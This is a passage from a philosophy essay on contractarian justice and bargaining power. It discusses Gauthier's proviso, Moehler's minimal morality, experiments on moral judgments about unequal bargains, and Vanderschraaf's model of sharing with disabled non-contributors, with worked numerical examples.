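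Judges are also badly placed to work out how much of a price reflects a history of injustice. Stone therefore suggests that legislatures consider mandatory terms for the kinds of contract where such exploitation is most likely. Examples of mandatory terms include minimum wages and a landlord's duty to keep a home fit to live in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures for an imaginary job illustrate what such a term can do. A worker produces $10 an hour for an employer, needs $2 to subsist, and gets $3 because she has nowhere else to go. The employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus. A minimum wage of $6 would give each of them $4 of the surplus, and the employer would still want to hire her. But an employer for whom her work is worth only $5 would not hire her at that wage. Without the minimum, that job might have paid her $3, which she would have preferred to no job. The defender of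 unequal deals has a better argument here than in the salvage case, because no judge can correct the price of a deal that never takes place. Whether a minimum wage protects workers like her depends on how many such employers there are and on what the law offers people who lose work.

### What people judge to be fair

Rawls thought it plainly wrong that a drummer should get more evenings to play because he minds the noise less. The psychologists Le Pargneux and Cushman later tested whether ordinary people share that reaction in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*. They ran five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States and registered their predictions in advance.

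Participants read short stories in which two men both benefit if one of them does something unpleasant. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch, and one of them must climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he has more to lose. Participants rated how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant task, or to refuse to do it himself. The researchers varied only which man asked or refused. Ratings ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 as neutral.

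The fourth and fifth experiments averaged five such ratings, including one of the man's character. The fifth, which had two parts, used new stories in which one man had better alternatives than the other. In one story, a plumber could easily find another electrician to work with, but the electrician urgently needed clients. The last column of the table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the ratings, measured in standard deviations.

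| Experiment | What the man did | Stronger party | Weaker party | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked the other to do the task | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refused to do the task | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Refused (five ratings) | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | Asked (alternatives differ) | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| 5b | Refused (alternatives differ) | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

Participants consistently allowed the stronger man more, but they did not much admire him for using his position. His refusal scored close to neutral in the second experiment and below neutral in the fourth and fifth, so the results show tolerance more than approval. The effect also varied greatly between stories. It was largest when one colleague stood to earn a $100,000 bonus from a deal and the other nothing. When two men had to save their paintings from the rain, the difference was not statistically significant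 in the first experiment.

The third experiment does not fit bargaining theory well. The researchers varied how much the weaker man had at stake, for example by making his bonus $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. In theory, a man with more to lose should have to concede more. But participants' ratings of his refusal hardly changed, averaging 32.8, 30.8 and 31.3 as his position got weaker.

Participants may have thought that whoever has more to gain should do the work. Le Pargneux and Cushman accept that many probably reasoned like this, and suggest that the rule is a quick way of predicting how a negotiation would end. But people who regard each other as equals could also adopt the rule, and Le Pargneux and Cushman concede in a footnote that it might pass Scanlon's test of being a principle nobody could reasonably reject. The results are therefore weak evidence that people think power itself deserves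 a reward.

The stories also leave out most of what worries critics of unequal bargains. They describe single encounters between two men with common American names, and at worst the loser gets muddy or wastes some time. Le Pargneux and Cushman did not test cases in which the weaker party loses more by doing the task than he gains, and they expect people to condemn outright extortion.

In a later study, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people to judge the morally best split of a fixed amount of money between two others. Whether the two parties negotiated through a take-it-or-leave-it offer or could trade with a third party instead, judgments overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted them precisely. In a donation setting, where nobody had to agree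 to anything, the judgments reversed and reflected a concern for equality or for the worse-off. The preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants and describes the donation setting as closely matched to the others. A further preprint, *Hard bargains and even splits*, reports the same pattern and reversal among 6,304 people in nine countries.

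This is better evidence that people accept bargaining power as a reason for unequal shares, since the participants were dividing money rather than assigning a chore. It also shows that they accept it only in narrow circumstances. If the two farmers had to agree how to divide 100 units, observers would probably think it fair for A to get more than half. If a stranger gave them the same 100 units, observers would probably want B to get at least half. A party that can present a question as a negotiation therefore gains an advantage before making any offer.

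### Moral judgment as imagined bargaining

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues offer a general theory of moral psychology that would explain such judgments. They start from the widely shared view that morality helps people with conflicting interests live together. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate until they found an arrangement that benefited them all. Since this usually takes too much time and effort, people use shortcuts. They settle on reusable rules or imagine how a negotiation would go.

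On this theory, respect for rules and concern for welfare, which psychologists often treat as rival systems, are both low-effort ways of approximating an agreement. The theory also explains why people sometimes set a rule aside, since a change in circumstances can make a different agreement better for everyone.

Despite its name, the theory is closer to contractarianism than to contractualism, because the imagined bargainers keep their actual advantages. Levine and colleagues use the Nash solution as their simplest model. In one of their examples, a rich baker has bread he hardly wants and a poor customer needs both the bread and her money. Giving her the bread for free would produce the greatest total benefit, but the theory predicts that she will pay something for it.

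The commentaries published with the article cover inequality, moral hierarchy and slavery, among other subjects, and one proposes a version of the theory based on impartial deliberation as a guide for AI systems. Slavery is an especially awkward case because a slave who obeys to avoid a whipping does better than one who refuses, just as B does better by paying A than by losing his land to the ditch. If moral judgments followed the bargain people would strike from their actual positions, observers should think that the slave ought to obey, but hardly anyone now thinks this.

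If people imagine a bargain that the slave enters as a free person, something other than bargaining must explain why they start from freedom. A contractarian who wants a fair starting point faces the same problem. Levine and colleagues do not claim to explain every part of morality, and they note that many people believe in basic rights even for those with little or no bargaining power.

If the theory is largely right, the experiments give contractarians less support than they might seem to. People would approve of terms that favour the strong because their moral sense developed to anticipate what the strong can obtain. Their approval would then be another effect of power and could not independently confirm that the terms are fair. Le Pargneux and Cushman similarly conclude that reducing inequality may require people to go against some of their moral intuitions.

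Egalitarians have reason to be wary of this conclusion, however. Some of the same psychologists also trace people's dislike of unequal shares to the logic of bargaining, so an argument that discredits one intuition because of its origin may discredit the other. Someone who trusts people's judgments about the donation but not about the negotiation needs a further reason for treating them differently.

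The evidence is more useful for predicting which agreements people will tolerate than for judging which are fair. Le Pargneux and Cushman review earlier experiments with economic games, which found that advantaged players tend to favor themselves when judging what is fair, while disadvantaged players sometimes judge against their own interests. A weak party may therefore keep an unequal agreement because he believes he deserves no better, but neither his compliance nor onlookers' approval would show that he is right.

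## Correcting the starting point of the bargain

A contractarian who wants to show that the farmers' terms are fair has to defend the fallbacks from which they bargain.

He faces the contractarian's dilemma again here. If he leaves the fallbacks as force made them, the agreement rewards A for her ditch. If he corrects them by a moral rule, he can no longer use the agreement to explain that rule.

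The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for starting the bargain from fair conditions. Some contractarians argue that fair starting conditions follow from rationality itself. Others argue that self-interested people have strategic reasons to want them, because an agreement that begins in coercion will not be secure. James Buchanan used neither argument, and took each party's starting point to be whatever conflict would leave it with if there were no agreement.

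### Buchanan's natural distribution

Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, wanted to start "from here, from where we are", and not from a world whose people had a different history. To explain how rights arise, he described people without law. Each divides his effort among producing goods, taking other people's and guarding his own, until no further change would leave him better off. Buchanan called the resulting holdings the *natural distribution*, which is unequal because people differ in strength and skill. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan’s Theory*, quotes the passage in which Buchanan allows "quite explicitly" for this inequality.

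People waste effort raiding each other's goods and guarding their own, so they can gain from a disarmament contract, in which they promise to leave each other's goods alone. According to the economics website Econlib, Buchanan's full constitutional contract also defines people's rights, limits the state that enforces those rights, and sets the rules for collective decisions about other public goods.

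Disarmament may not suit the poorest, however. Suppose that fighting leaves A with 40 and B with 10, and that in peace A's land would yield 92 and B's would yield 8. B would lose 2 units by giving up raiding, so he has no reason to respect A's fence until she gives him at least that much. Buchanan saw that people might have to make such one-sided transfers before they could agree on property at all. B's transfer requires no appeal to morality, but he gets it only because he can raid A, so a neighbour too frail to raid would get nothing.

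Buchanan accepted the consequence of this reasoning. He wrote that if some people are much stronger than others, the contract may resemble slavery. The weak would produce goods for the strong in return for keeping something above bare subsistence, which they might be unable to secure while the fighting went on. Carole Pateman objected that such a theory justifies the subjugation of the weak.

Buchanan's defenders can say that he was describing how people get from conflict to law, and that the strong will not consent to reforms that ignore what they already hold. That is a fair point about feasibility. It gives the slave a reason to prefer the contract to fighting, but no reason to think he owes the master anything, and he may reasonably drop the contract as soon as he can do better.

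Buchanan's theory does give some weak parties a way to improve their position. In *Postconstitutional Contract*, a chapter of the same book, he considers a rich person, A, in a state where the majority may take whatever it likes. A nominally owns 75 units but expects to keep only 65 on average after the votes. Buchanan argues that she should have preferred a smaller claim at the outset, together with limits on what the majority may do. B, who expects to gain from the votes, should likewise prefer a larger claim and the same limits, since both would face less uncertainty. B could in effect sell his power to tax A for a larger share of the land. But he has that power only if he has a vote, and people who enter the contract as something like slaves are unlikely to have one.

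### Gauthier's proviso

In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, Buchanan allowed that a contractarian might start from the natural boundaries of people's rights, if such boundaries exist. Gauthier tried to find them. He thought that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*).

Gauthier's correction is a *proviso*, which he adapted from Locke's condition that someone who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids people to improve their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's. For Gauthier, A has worsened B's position if B would have fared better in A's absence.

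The ditch fails this test, because B's land would be intact if A did not exist. The boat owner who charges $100,000 for a rescue passes it, because the man would have drowned without her. However greedy her price, she has not worsened his position. The proviso therefore lets people profit from others' trouble as long as they did not cause it.

Suppose that A takes 15 of her 40 units from B's harvest every year. The proviso sets each farmer's fallback at 25, and they divide the 100 units equally, as they would have if A's grandfather had never seized land from B's family.

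A will ask why she should bargain from 25 when she can have 40 by raiding. Gauthier answers with a story about masters and slaves in *Morals by Agreement*. The masters live off the slaves' labour but spend a great deal forcing them to work. They realise that both sides would gain if the slaves served willingly, because everyone could share what the masters now spend on whips and guards. The two sides strike a bargain, and the masters give up their means of coercion. The former slaves then stop serving because they see no reason to continue.

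For example, a slave grows 60 units and keeps 10. The master takes 50 and pays her overseers 20, which leaves her with 30. If the slave worked willingly, they would save the 20, and the Nash solution would give the master 40 and the slave 20. But once the overseers are gone, the slave can keep all 60. The bargain offered him only partial relief from the master's coercion, which has now ended.

Gauthier is right if the master cannot bring the overseers back. If she can, the slave has to consider what happens after he refuses. Suppose he values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, and renewed force would put him back on 10 units a year forever. If the master needs two years to restore force, refusing gains him 76 units at present value but later loses him 81, so he goes on serving. If she needs three years, he gains 108 and loses 73, so he stops. If he refuses, the master will want to restore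 force in either case, since she gets 30 units with overseers and nothing without them. A coerced bargain can therefore last as long as the master is able to restore force quickly.

A master who has heard Gauthier's story may expect her slaves to stop serving after the bargain, so she can keep the overseers and never offer it. If she gets 30 as a slaveholder and could earn 25 by her own work, she does better keeping slaves unless cooperating with free people would bring her more than another 5. Gauthier's argument shows that she cannot get willing service on the terms she imposed by force, but not that she gains by accepting the proviso.

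Gauthier also thought it rational to be *narrowly compliant*, which means keeping only bargains that are roughly fair. Somebody who keeps any agreement that is better than the fallback gives others a reason to make the fallback worse. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in his account of this disposition, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, amended the definition to solve it. Even with the amended definition, the weaker party may be unable to bear the loss from refusing an unfair bargain. If B will accept no less than 50 and A insists on 65, they fail to agree and get the fallback of 40 and 10. Compared with a split of 65 and 35, each loses 25 units, which is well under half of A's income but most of B's.

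### What the proviso leaves alone

If A earns 40 because she is a better farmer, or because her soil is richer and her taking it left nobody worse off, the proviso requires no correction. The fallbacks stay at 40 and 10, and the split stays at 65 and 35. Rawls regarded natural talents as morally arbitrary, so he would not let them determine the terms in this way. Gauthier thought people's talents were their own, to use as they liked so long as they did not gain by making others worse off.

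Equal fallbacks don't guarantee equal terms either. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, imagines that Mary and Marty will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing if they can't. Mary hardly cares about the money, while Marty is desperate for it. She refuses to take less than $75, so he accepts $25. Neither has harmed the other, and both would get nothing without a deal, but Marty does worse because he needs the money more.

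Applying the proviso also requires knowing how B would have fared without A, which may be hard to find out. If the two families have lived side by side for two centuries, nobody knows. If each farmer would have had anywhere between 15 and 35 without the other, B's proper share under the Nash solution could be anything from 40 to 60.

Lehning raises the other half of the dilemma, which is that a contract does not explain rights in Gauthier's theory, because they are the basis for the agreement and not something the parties agree on. Stark sharpens the difficulty by pointing out that, for contractarians who rely on bargaining, nothing is just or unjust until people have principles of justice. Such a contractarian cannot complain that A stole the 15 units, because B does not yet own anything. Gauthier avoids the word "stole" by asking only whether A worsened B's position. But he still has to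 explain why a self-interested A should care whether she did, and his answer depends on the story about the slaves.

Gauthier came to doubt much of this. According to the philosopher Michael Moehler, critics such as Robert Goodin showed that Gauthier's bargaining theory relied on substantial moral premises. In 1993 Gauthier replaced his own rule for dividing the surplus with the Nash solution. In 2013 he rejected the idea that morality should come from a bargain between people who each maximise their own gains.

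He now proposed *maximin proportionate gain* for choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes. It expresses each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain from cooperation, and makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

With their original fallbacks, the farmers get 65 and 35, as they did under Gauthier's old rule. Moehler thinks Gauthier was trying to reinstate that rule under a new name. The revision changes the reason for accepting the terms, but it doesn't help B unless something else has already corrected his fallback.

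### Whether rational bargainers must be symmetrical

Even after their fallbacks are corrected, the parties must still divide the surplus. If both farmers start from 25, they end at 50 each only because the rule treats them alike, as the symmetry condition in Nash's theory requires. Contractarians would like to derive this condition from rationality. Suppose the farmers' prospects are identical and both reason perfectly. Any reason A has to hold out for 60 is then also a reason for B to do so, but they can't both get 60. An equal split looks like the only demand that both can rationally make.

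In 2014 John Thrasher argued against this derivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that symmetry is a substantive constraint that contractarians are not entitled to assume. Johanna Thoma defended such assumptions in 2015.

Thrasher seems right about actual bargainers. Suppose a custom in the valley gives 60 to whichever family settled there first, and A's family did. If B expects A to demand 60, he does best to ask for 40, since asking for more would leave both with their fallbacks. A has no reason to ask for less than 60. Neither has made a mistake, even though they are treating each other unequally.

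A defender of symmetry can reply that the question is what people would agree to if we knew only their fallbacks and the benefits open to them, not what two particular farmers would settle on. On that description, A and B are interchangeable. This is a good reply, but it needs a reason for including fallbacks in the description while leaving out custom and patience. Such a reason is hard to find in the idea of choosing effective means to one's ends.

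The dispute matters to B, though less than his fallback does. Suppose A's greater patience gets her 70 percent of any surplus. With the original fallbacks, A gets 75 and B gets 25. Imposing symmetry alone raises B's share to 35, while applying the proviso alone raises it to 40, because A then takes 35 of the surplus of 50 on top of her fallback of 25. B gets 50 only if both are applied.

### Basic needs first, bargaining power after

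Moehler's own theory raises the fallback only as far as basic needs require. In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, Moehler (2010) argued that the Nash solution cannot keep cooperation stable among people who deal with each other repeatedly. He proposed bringing each party up to a minimum standard of living and then applying the Nash solution from there. He thought this would lead to a minimal welfare state.

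In *Minimal Morality* (2018) he developed this into the *weak principle of universalisation*. In a conflict, people may pursue their interests only if their opponents can start from a minimum standard of living, where the goods in dispute permit it. Above that level, relative bargaining power determines what each side gets. His reason, as Messina and Wiens (2020) summarise it in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, is that people left with too little will use violence to take what they can.

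Moehler offers the weak principle as only part of morality, since people who share moral ideals can live by richer rules. It is for conflicts in which the parties are prepared to fight and have no common principle, convention or arbitrator to turn to. The Dutch dispute over slaughter would not qualify, because the parties have courts and a parliament.

Moehler also assumes that the parties are prudent and prefer peace on nearly any terms to violence. The theory therefore doesn't cover people who would rather fight than give up their favoured moral principle. These are some of the people who make conflicts over values dangerous, and they may include the absolutists in the surveys of settlers and refugees.

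Within these limits the principle protects B directly. Suppose the minimum standard of living is 30. A already has 40, so her fallback stays the same, while B's rises from 10 to 30. That leaves a surplus of 30 out of the 100, which the farmers split equally, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. B gets 10 more than under the Nash solution. A fight would still leave him with only 10, but A may not use that fact against him.

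The protection weakens as A grows stronger. The table keeps B's own fallback at 10 and the floor at 30.

| A's fallback | Nash solution (A, B) | Floor of 30, then Nash (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65, 35 | 55, 45 |
| 60 | 75, 25 | 65, 35 |
| 70 | 80, 20 | 70, 30 |
| 80 | 85, 15 | No division gives A 80 and B 30 |

If A's fallback is 70, the agreement gives her no more than she could get by fighting. If it is 80, her fallback and B's floor of 30 add up to 110, but there are only 100 units. Giving B his 30 leaves A with at most 70, so a prudent A will fight. She then gets 80 and B gets 10, which is less than he would have had without the floor.

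How much A must concede under the principle depends on how we read "if the goods in dispute permit it". If the phrase means that there is physically enough to feed both farmers, the 100 units are enough, and A must accept less than she could win. Justice may require this of her, but the principle is then no longer advice for a prudent person. If the phrase covers only what A can give up without being worse off than with no agreement, B can have at most 20.

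Moehler addressed a related case in 2010, applying the ordinary Nash solution when both parties are below subsistence and the surplus is too small to lift them both to it. If that solution also applies when only one party is below subsistence, the split is 85 to 15, and B gets half of what he needs. So the most B can be sure of under the principle, against an opponent this strong, is somewhere between 15 and 20. Someone other than A would have to guarantee B a minimum that holds however strong A is.

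### Whether prudence is enough

Moehler argued that the weak principle is decent and that it is the only principle on which purely prudent people could settle. Messina and Wiens tested the second claim by modeling his informal argument as a game.

Two players, Rowan and Collins, repeatedly dispute a quantity of goods. Each has to choose a principle without negotiating, and if they choose differently, they fight. In Moehler's version they have three options: Rowan gets everything, Collins gets everything, or they follow the weak principle. Only the weak principle gives both players more than a fight would. If each expects the other to choose it, neither gains by choosing anything else.

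Even this short list contains another stable outcome. If Rowan and Collins both always demand everything, neither can gain by changing alone, because they will fight anyway. Messina and Wiens help Moehler rule this out. A player who knows that the other will never surrender can see that demanding everything always ends in a fight, while choosing the weak principle at least offers a chance of peace. So a player who strongly dislikes violence will choose the weak principle.

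This defence assumes that fighting is better than getting nothing. If fighting would leave Collins worse off than surrendering, a rule that gives Rowan everything is also stable, because Collins gains nothing by resisting it. Very weak people may be in this position.

The larger objection is that the list of rational principles is too long. Messina and Wiens add principles that simply fix each player's share. Suppose Rowan's bargaining power would bring him three quarters of the goods, and a rival rule gives him three eighths. If he expects Collins to follow the rival rule, and three eighths is more than he would get from a fight, he does best to follow it too. For the farmers, with fallbacks of 40 and 10, every division strictly between 40–60 and 90–10 leaves both better off than fighting and is therefore rational in this sense, as the folk theorem would lead one to expect. There are infinitely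 many such rules, and most refer to neither basic needs nor power.

The players in Moehler's game choose without bargaining, so Rowan cannot use his strength to reject an offer, though it may feel irrational for a strong player to accept less than his strength could bring. Messina and Wiens agree that known differences in power might draw both players' attention to one division rather than another, but a custom could do the same. Either would explain how people settle on one rule among many, without making the other rules irrational.

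Moehler narrows the choice by giving rational people two "fundamental interests". They must be able to defend their interests as far as their actual capacities allow, and they must start from a position in which their basic needs are secure. Messina and Wiens argue that neither follows from the standard theory of rationality, which requires only that people get as much as they can of what they want, given what they expect others to do. They suggest that Moehler could defend the two interests by appeal to autonomy, a thin idea of fairness or facts about human beings. He would then have a good case for securing basic needs, but it would rest on more than prudence.

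Moehler had made much the same objection to Edward McClennen's proposal that fully rational people would choose the most equal efficient division that leaves everyone better off than conflict. McClennen's rule would give the farmers 50 each. If A's fallback were 60, it would give B almost 40, compared with 35 under Moehler's principle. Moehler argued that people who choose this way are better described as reasonable than as rational, because moral considerations constrain them.

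The original example of the farmers shows why the floor is hard to defend on grounds of stability. The ordinary Nash solution gives B 35, which is already above his minimum of 30. He doesn't need to take anything by force, so A gains no security by letting him have 45. Messina and Wiens argue that whenever the Nash solution meets the weaker party's needs, the stronger party has no prudential reason to give more, even though the weaker party would like it.

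Messina and Wiens offer a proof that when the Nash solution leaves B below the floor, A should refuse the weak principle even if B's threat to fight is credible, because she would do better in the fight. The proof depends on how they apply the floor. In the farmers' case, they would take B's shortfall of 20 out of the 100 and give it to him, then let the two bargain over the remaining 80 as though his fallback were 30. A would then get 55, less than her fallback of 60, so she fights. But this compensates B twice for the same shortfall, once in goods and again in bargaining power. If the floor simply replaces his fallback, as in the table, A gets 65 and has a reason to agree. On that simpler reading, their proof fails when A's fallback is between 50 and 70 but holds when it is above 70.

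Their other argument holds on either reading. With A's fallback at 60, the Nash solution gives B 25 and a fight gives him 10, so it is unclear why he would fight. One answer is that he cannot live on 25, which makes it no better to him than 10. No guaranteed share below 30 would then give him a reason to keep the peace, and A would have to offer him 30 for her own sake. In that case the floor is already part of what B wants, and any sensible bargain would include it without Moehler's principle. If B can get by on 25, however miserably, it is prudent for him to accept it. It is hard to see a case in between where prudent bargainers would need the principle and also have reason to adopt it.

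Moehler has replied in several ways. In 2010 he explained that the raised starting point reflects what people need in the short run before they can take an interest in long-run cooperation. This is plausible for a hungry man, who may discount the future so heavily that a better deal next year means nothing to him. But it only supports giving him enough to eat, and B's 35 is already enough for that.

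He also appeals to uncertainty. Each party has to imagine itself in other people's positions in future conflicts, and may therefore want the floor as insurance. The value of this insurance to A depends on how often she expects to be weak. With the stronger party's fallback at 60, the floor moves 10 units from the stronger party to the weaker. If A expects to be the stronger in nine conflicts out of ten, she should want the insurance only if a unit is worth at least nine times as much to her when she is poor. That could be true when her survival is at stake. The appeal to uncertainty does little to justify anything more generous, and it gives people who are confident that they will always be strong no reason to accept the floor.

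Messina and Wiens consider the further reply that concessions might enlarge the total, for example because a well-fed B works harder. If A's fallback is 80, the joint harvest would have to grow from 100 to 120 for her to do as well with the floor as under the ordinary Nash solution. She would then get 85 and B would get 35. Messina and Wiens add that some smaller or larger concession might raise the total just as well, so the argument would not single out Moehler's principle.

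In his last defence, which concerns method, Moehler says that he used game theory only to express his argument more clearly, and that moral theory may not have the same boundaries as game theory. Messina and Wiens answer that a theorist who uses a formal model has to state his assumptions, and that their model does produce Moehler's conclusion when they add his. Moehler (2020) replies to four other commentators in *Minimal Morality, Bargaining Power, and Moral Constraint*, including Peter Vanderschraaf, who had written about the stability of the principle.

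Even people who accept the principle may want more than it offers. *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) takes Moehler's account for granted and argues that it supports only very limited cooperation. It proposes intermediate levels of morality for people who share some values but not enough for a full moral consensus. B would have good reason to prefer one of these, since the minimal level protects only his basic needs and lets A use her power over everything beyond them.

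The prudential argument for the floor also depends on B being dangerous. Moehler takes from Hobbes the idea that people are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, which gives A a reason to care whether B is desperate. But when A's fallback is 60, she gets 10 units less with the floor than under the Nash solution. If a fence and two guards would keep her safe for 6 units, it is more prudent for her to buy that protection than to accept the floor.

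## People who have nothing to offer or to threaten

A would pay for a fence and two guards only because B could hurt her. Suppose the two farmers have a neighbour, C, who was born with severe disabilities. She will always need care and can neither work nor harm anyone. C is a non-contributor, and even the prudential case for Moehler's floor gives A no reason to support her.

Two philosophers, Eva Kittay in *Love's Labor* (1999) and Martha Nussbaum in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), made people like C central to the case against contractarianism. Philosophers now call their complaint the *vulnerability objection*. It runs as follows:

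- Justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because each of them gains.
- Such people will share what they produce only with those whose inclusion leaves the rest no worse off.
- The inclusion of some people always leaves the rest worse off.
- On this view, then, those people have no claim of justice to anything.
- But it is unjust to let someone starve because she is disabled, so the view is wrong.

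Kittay adds that the contract will also undervalue the needs of C's caregivers. Both critics wanted to replace the social contract, Kittay with an ethics of care and Nussbaum with a theory of the capabilities that everyone should have. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) say that such critics think nobody can repair the fault from within contract theory.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us at all. Gauthier openly acknowledged that his theory leaves some people out, and he advised readers whose intuitions conflicted with it to trust the theory.

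Most contractarians would like a better answer. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes three claims a critic might make: that a society based on mutual advantage cannot protect C, that it might protect her but need not, and that it probably won't. Contractarians can refute the first with a single example of such a society protecting her. Examples can't refute the second, so they have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. Whether the third is true depends on the circumstances.

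### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf argued that the objection depends on the assumption that only people who contribute to the surplus may share in it. A society can punish those who refuse to contribute and still leave open how it treats those who can't. His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) develops a game to show that self-interested people could share with both contributors and people unable to contribute. Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) explains how the game works.

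Members of a community meet in pairs over repeated rounds with no fixed end. In each round, some are *providers*, who produce a good and decide how much of it to offer their partners. An *active recipient* can accept the offer or destroy the whole good, leaving both partners with nothing. An *inactive recipient* can do neither and gets whatever the provider chooses to give. People get their roles at random and change partners every round.

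An active recipient can therefore threaten the provider, while an inactive one is in C's position. Vanderschraaf adds a punishment rule to stop providers from keeping everything when they meet an inactive partner. A provider should offer half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Active recipients accept what innocent providers offer and reject every offer from guilty ones.

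The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Vanderschraaf. A village has 100 people, of whom 10 are permanently inactive. Each year, 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are too ill to do anything. A whole good is worth 100 points to the person who has it, and half a good is worth 71, because the first half does a hungry person more good than the second. (The points rise with the square root of the amount.)

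| Rule for providers | Average for each of the 90 | For each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with active recipients only | 65 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 71 | 71 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive | 74 | 0 |

The 90 do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active recipients. In any year, each of them has a one in three chance of having to give half a good to an inactive partner and losing 29 points, but also a two in nine chance of falling ill and receiving 71. On average they gain about 6 points, and the 10 permanently inactive villagers benefit from the same rule. The 90 gain only because half a good is worth well over half as much as a whole one. If it were worth exactly half, they would lose by sharing with everyone.

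As long as the others follow the rule, the threat of punishment gives a provider a selfish reason to give C her half. If he keeps a whole good when he should have shared it, he gains 29 points once. After that, nobody shares with him and active recipients destroy what he produces, so his yearly average drops from 71 to about 33, even if he keeps everything he can.

Vanderschraaf also asked whether sharing with everyone could benefit somebody who has unusually bad luck as a provider. Suppose that all the partners she meets in that role are inactive. Eriksson reports that she still does better under the rule of sharing with everyone than under the rule of sharing only with active recipients, provided that she herself is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. The village's values give the same figure if she is a provider whenever she is not inactive. Let p be the proportion of time she is inactive.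 She gains 70.71 points in each inactive round and loses 29.29 in each of the others, so she comes out ahead when

70.71p > 29.29(1 − p), or p > 0.2929.

The threshold therefore concerns how often a person who gives help must expect to need it herself, not how many permanently disabled people a community can support.

### Eriksson's reply

The game is a counterexample to the claim that protection is impossible, which Eriksson calls no small feat. But she points out that the able members could do even better by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive. In the village, this raises their average from 71 to 74, because they produce as much as before and divide it among fewer people. The threshold of 0.2929 does not answer her objection, which is about whether everyone else gains by including people who are inactive nearly all the time.

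Excluding C is also just as stable as including her. The villagers need only agree that a provider who gives her nothing remains innocent. The folk theorem implies that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, so Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf has to explain why self-interested people would choose punishments that protect C. An active recipient who punishes a guilty provider by rejecting the offer also loses her own share, and here she would be giving it up to enforce a rule that leaves her worse off.

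A defender could answer that Vanderschraaf claimed only that self-interested people *can* share with C, not that they will. Eriksson replies that people who knowingly choose the less profitable rule are not acting from self-interest. That is true of people choosing rules together, but less obviously true of someone born into a village that already shares with everyone. She cannot change the rule alone and would suffer for breaking it. Self-interested people might therefore keep an inclusive custom for a long time. C would be in danger once they could change the custom together, for example by a vote, which C would lose by 90 to 10 at best.

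In a later article in Swedish, *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage"), Eriksson (2024) allows that egoists might go on including people like C for two reasons. They may be unable to tell who is permanently inactive, or finding out may not be worth it. In the village, excluding the 10 is worth about 3 points a year to each of the 90. If only 1 villager in 100 were permanently inactive, excluding that person would be worth about 0.3 points a year to each of the others, and even a simple test might use up more than that.

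Eriksson doubts that either reason applies to modern societies. Severe disabilities are usually easy to recognise, and governments often help disabled people through separate programmes that they could abolish. The village example also understates the cost of inclusion, because C receives the same half share as anyone else, whereas someone who needs care day and night would cost the others far more. So the complaint that mutual advantage will *probably* fail to protect C seems right wherever people can identify her and her care is expensive.

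The remaining complaint is that C's protection depends on which rules her community happens to follow. Critics want a theory on which abandoning her is unjust wherever it happens. If justice is simply whatever mutually beneficial rules a community follows, then a village that shares with everyone except C does her no injustice. Asking for a different verdict seems reasonable, since it doesn't require the theory to guarantee that people will behave well, which no theory can do.

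Vanderschraaf could get that verdict by requiring people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson objects that this requirement is already a moral norm. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for starting from property rights that the agreement was supposed to produce, and she thinks he has made the same mistake. She finds his theory more promising as an explanation of our moral feelings. Over evolutionary time, it may not have been worth the effort to distinguish the permanently disabled from the temporarily ill, so people came to feel they should share with both. This could explain why nearly everyone thinks C has a claim without showing that C has one.

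### Finding something for C to contribute

Becker argues for accommodation and rehabilitation, which would turn some non-contributors into contributors. But Eriksson notes that self-interested people will pay for such help only if they expect to get back more than they spend, and they will never expect that from helping someone like C.

Becker proposed mutual insurance that would pay for a dignified standard of care for disabled people whom no rehabilitation could help. This works well for anyone who might become disabled later, because healthy people have a selfish reason to cover that risk. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who know they are healthy have no such reason to pay premiums that would also cover those who are already disabled.

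Suppose lifelong care costs 1,000 units and each of 99 healthy people has a 2 percent chance of needing it. They can insure one another for 20 units each. If they also cover C, who is certain to need care and cannot pay, the premium rises to about 30. They may fear disability enough to pay 30 if they have to, but they would rather pay 20 and leave her out.

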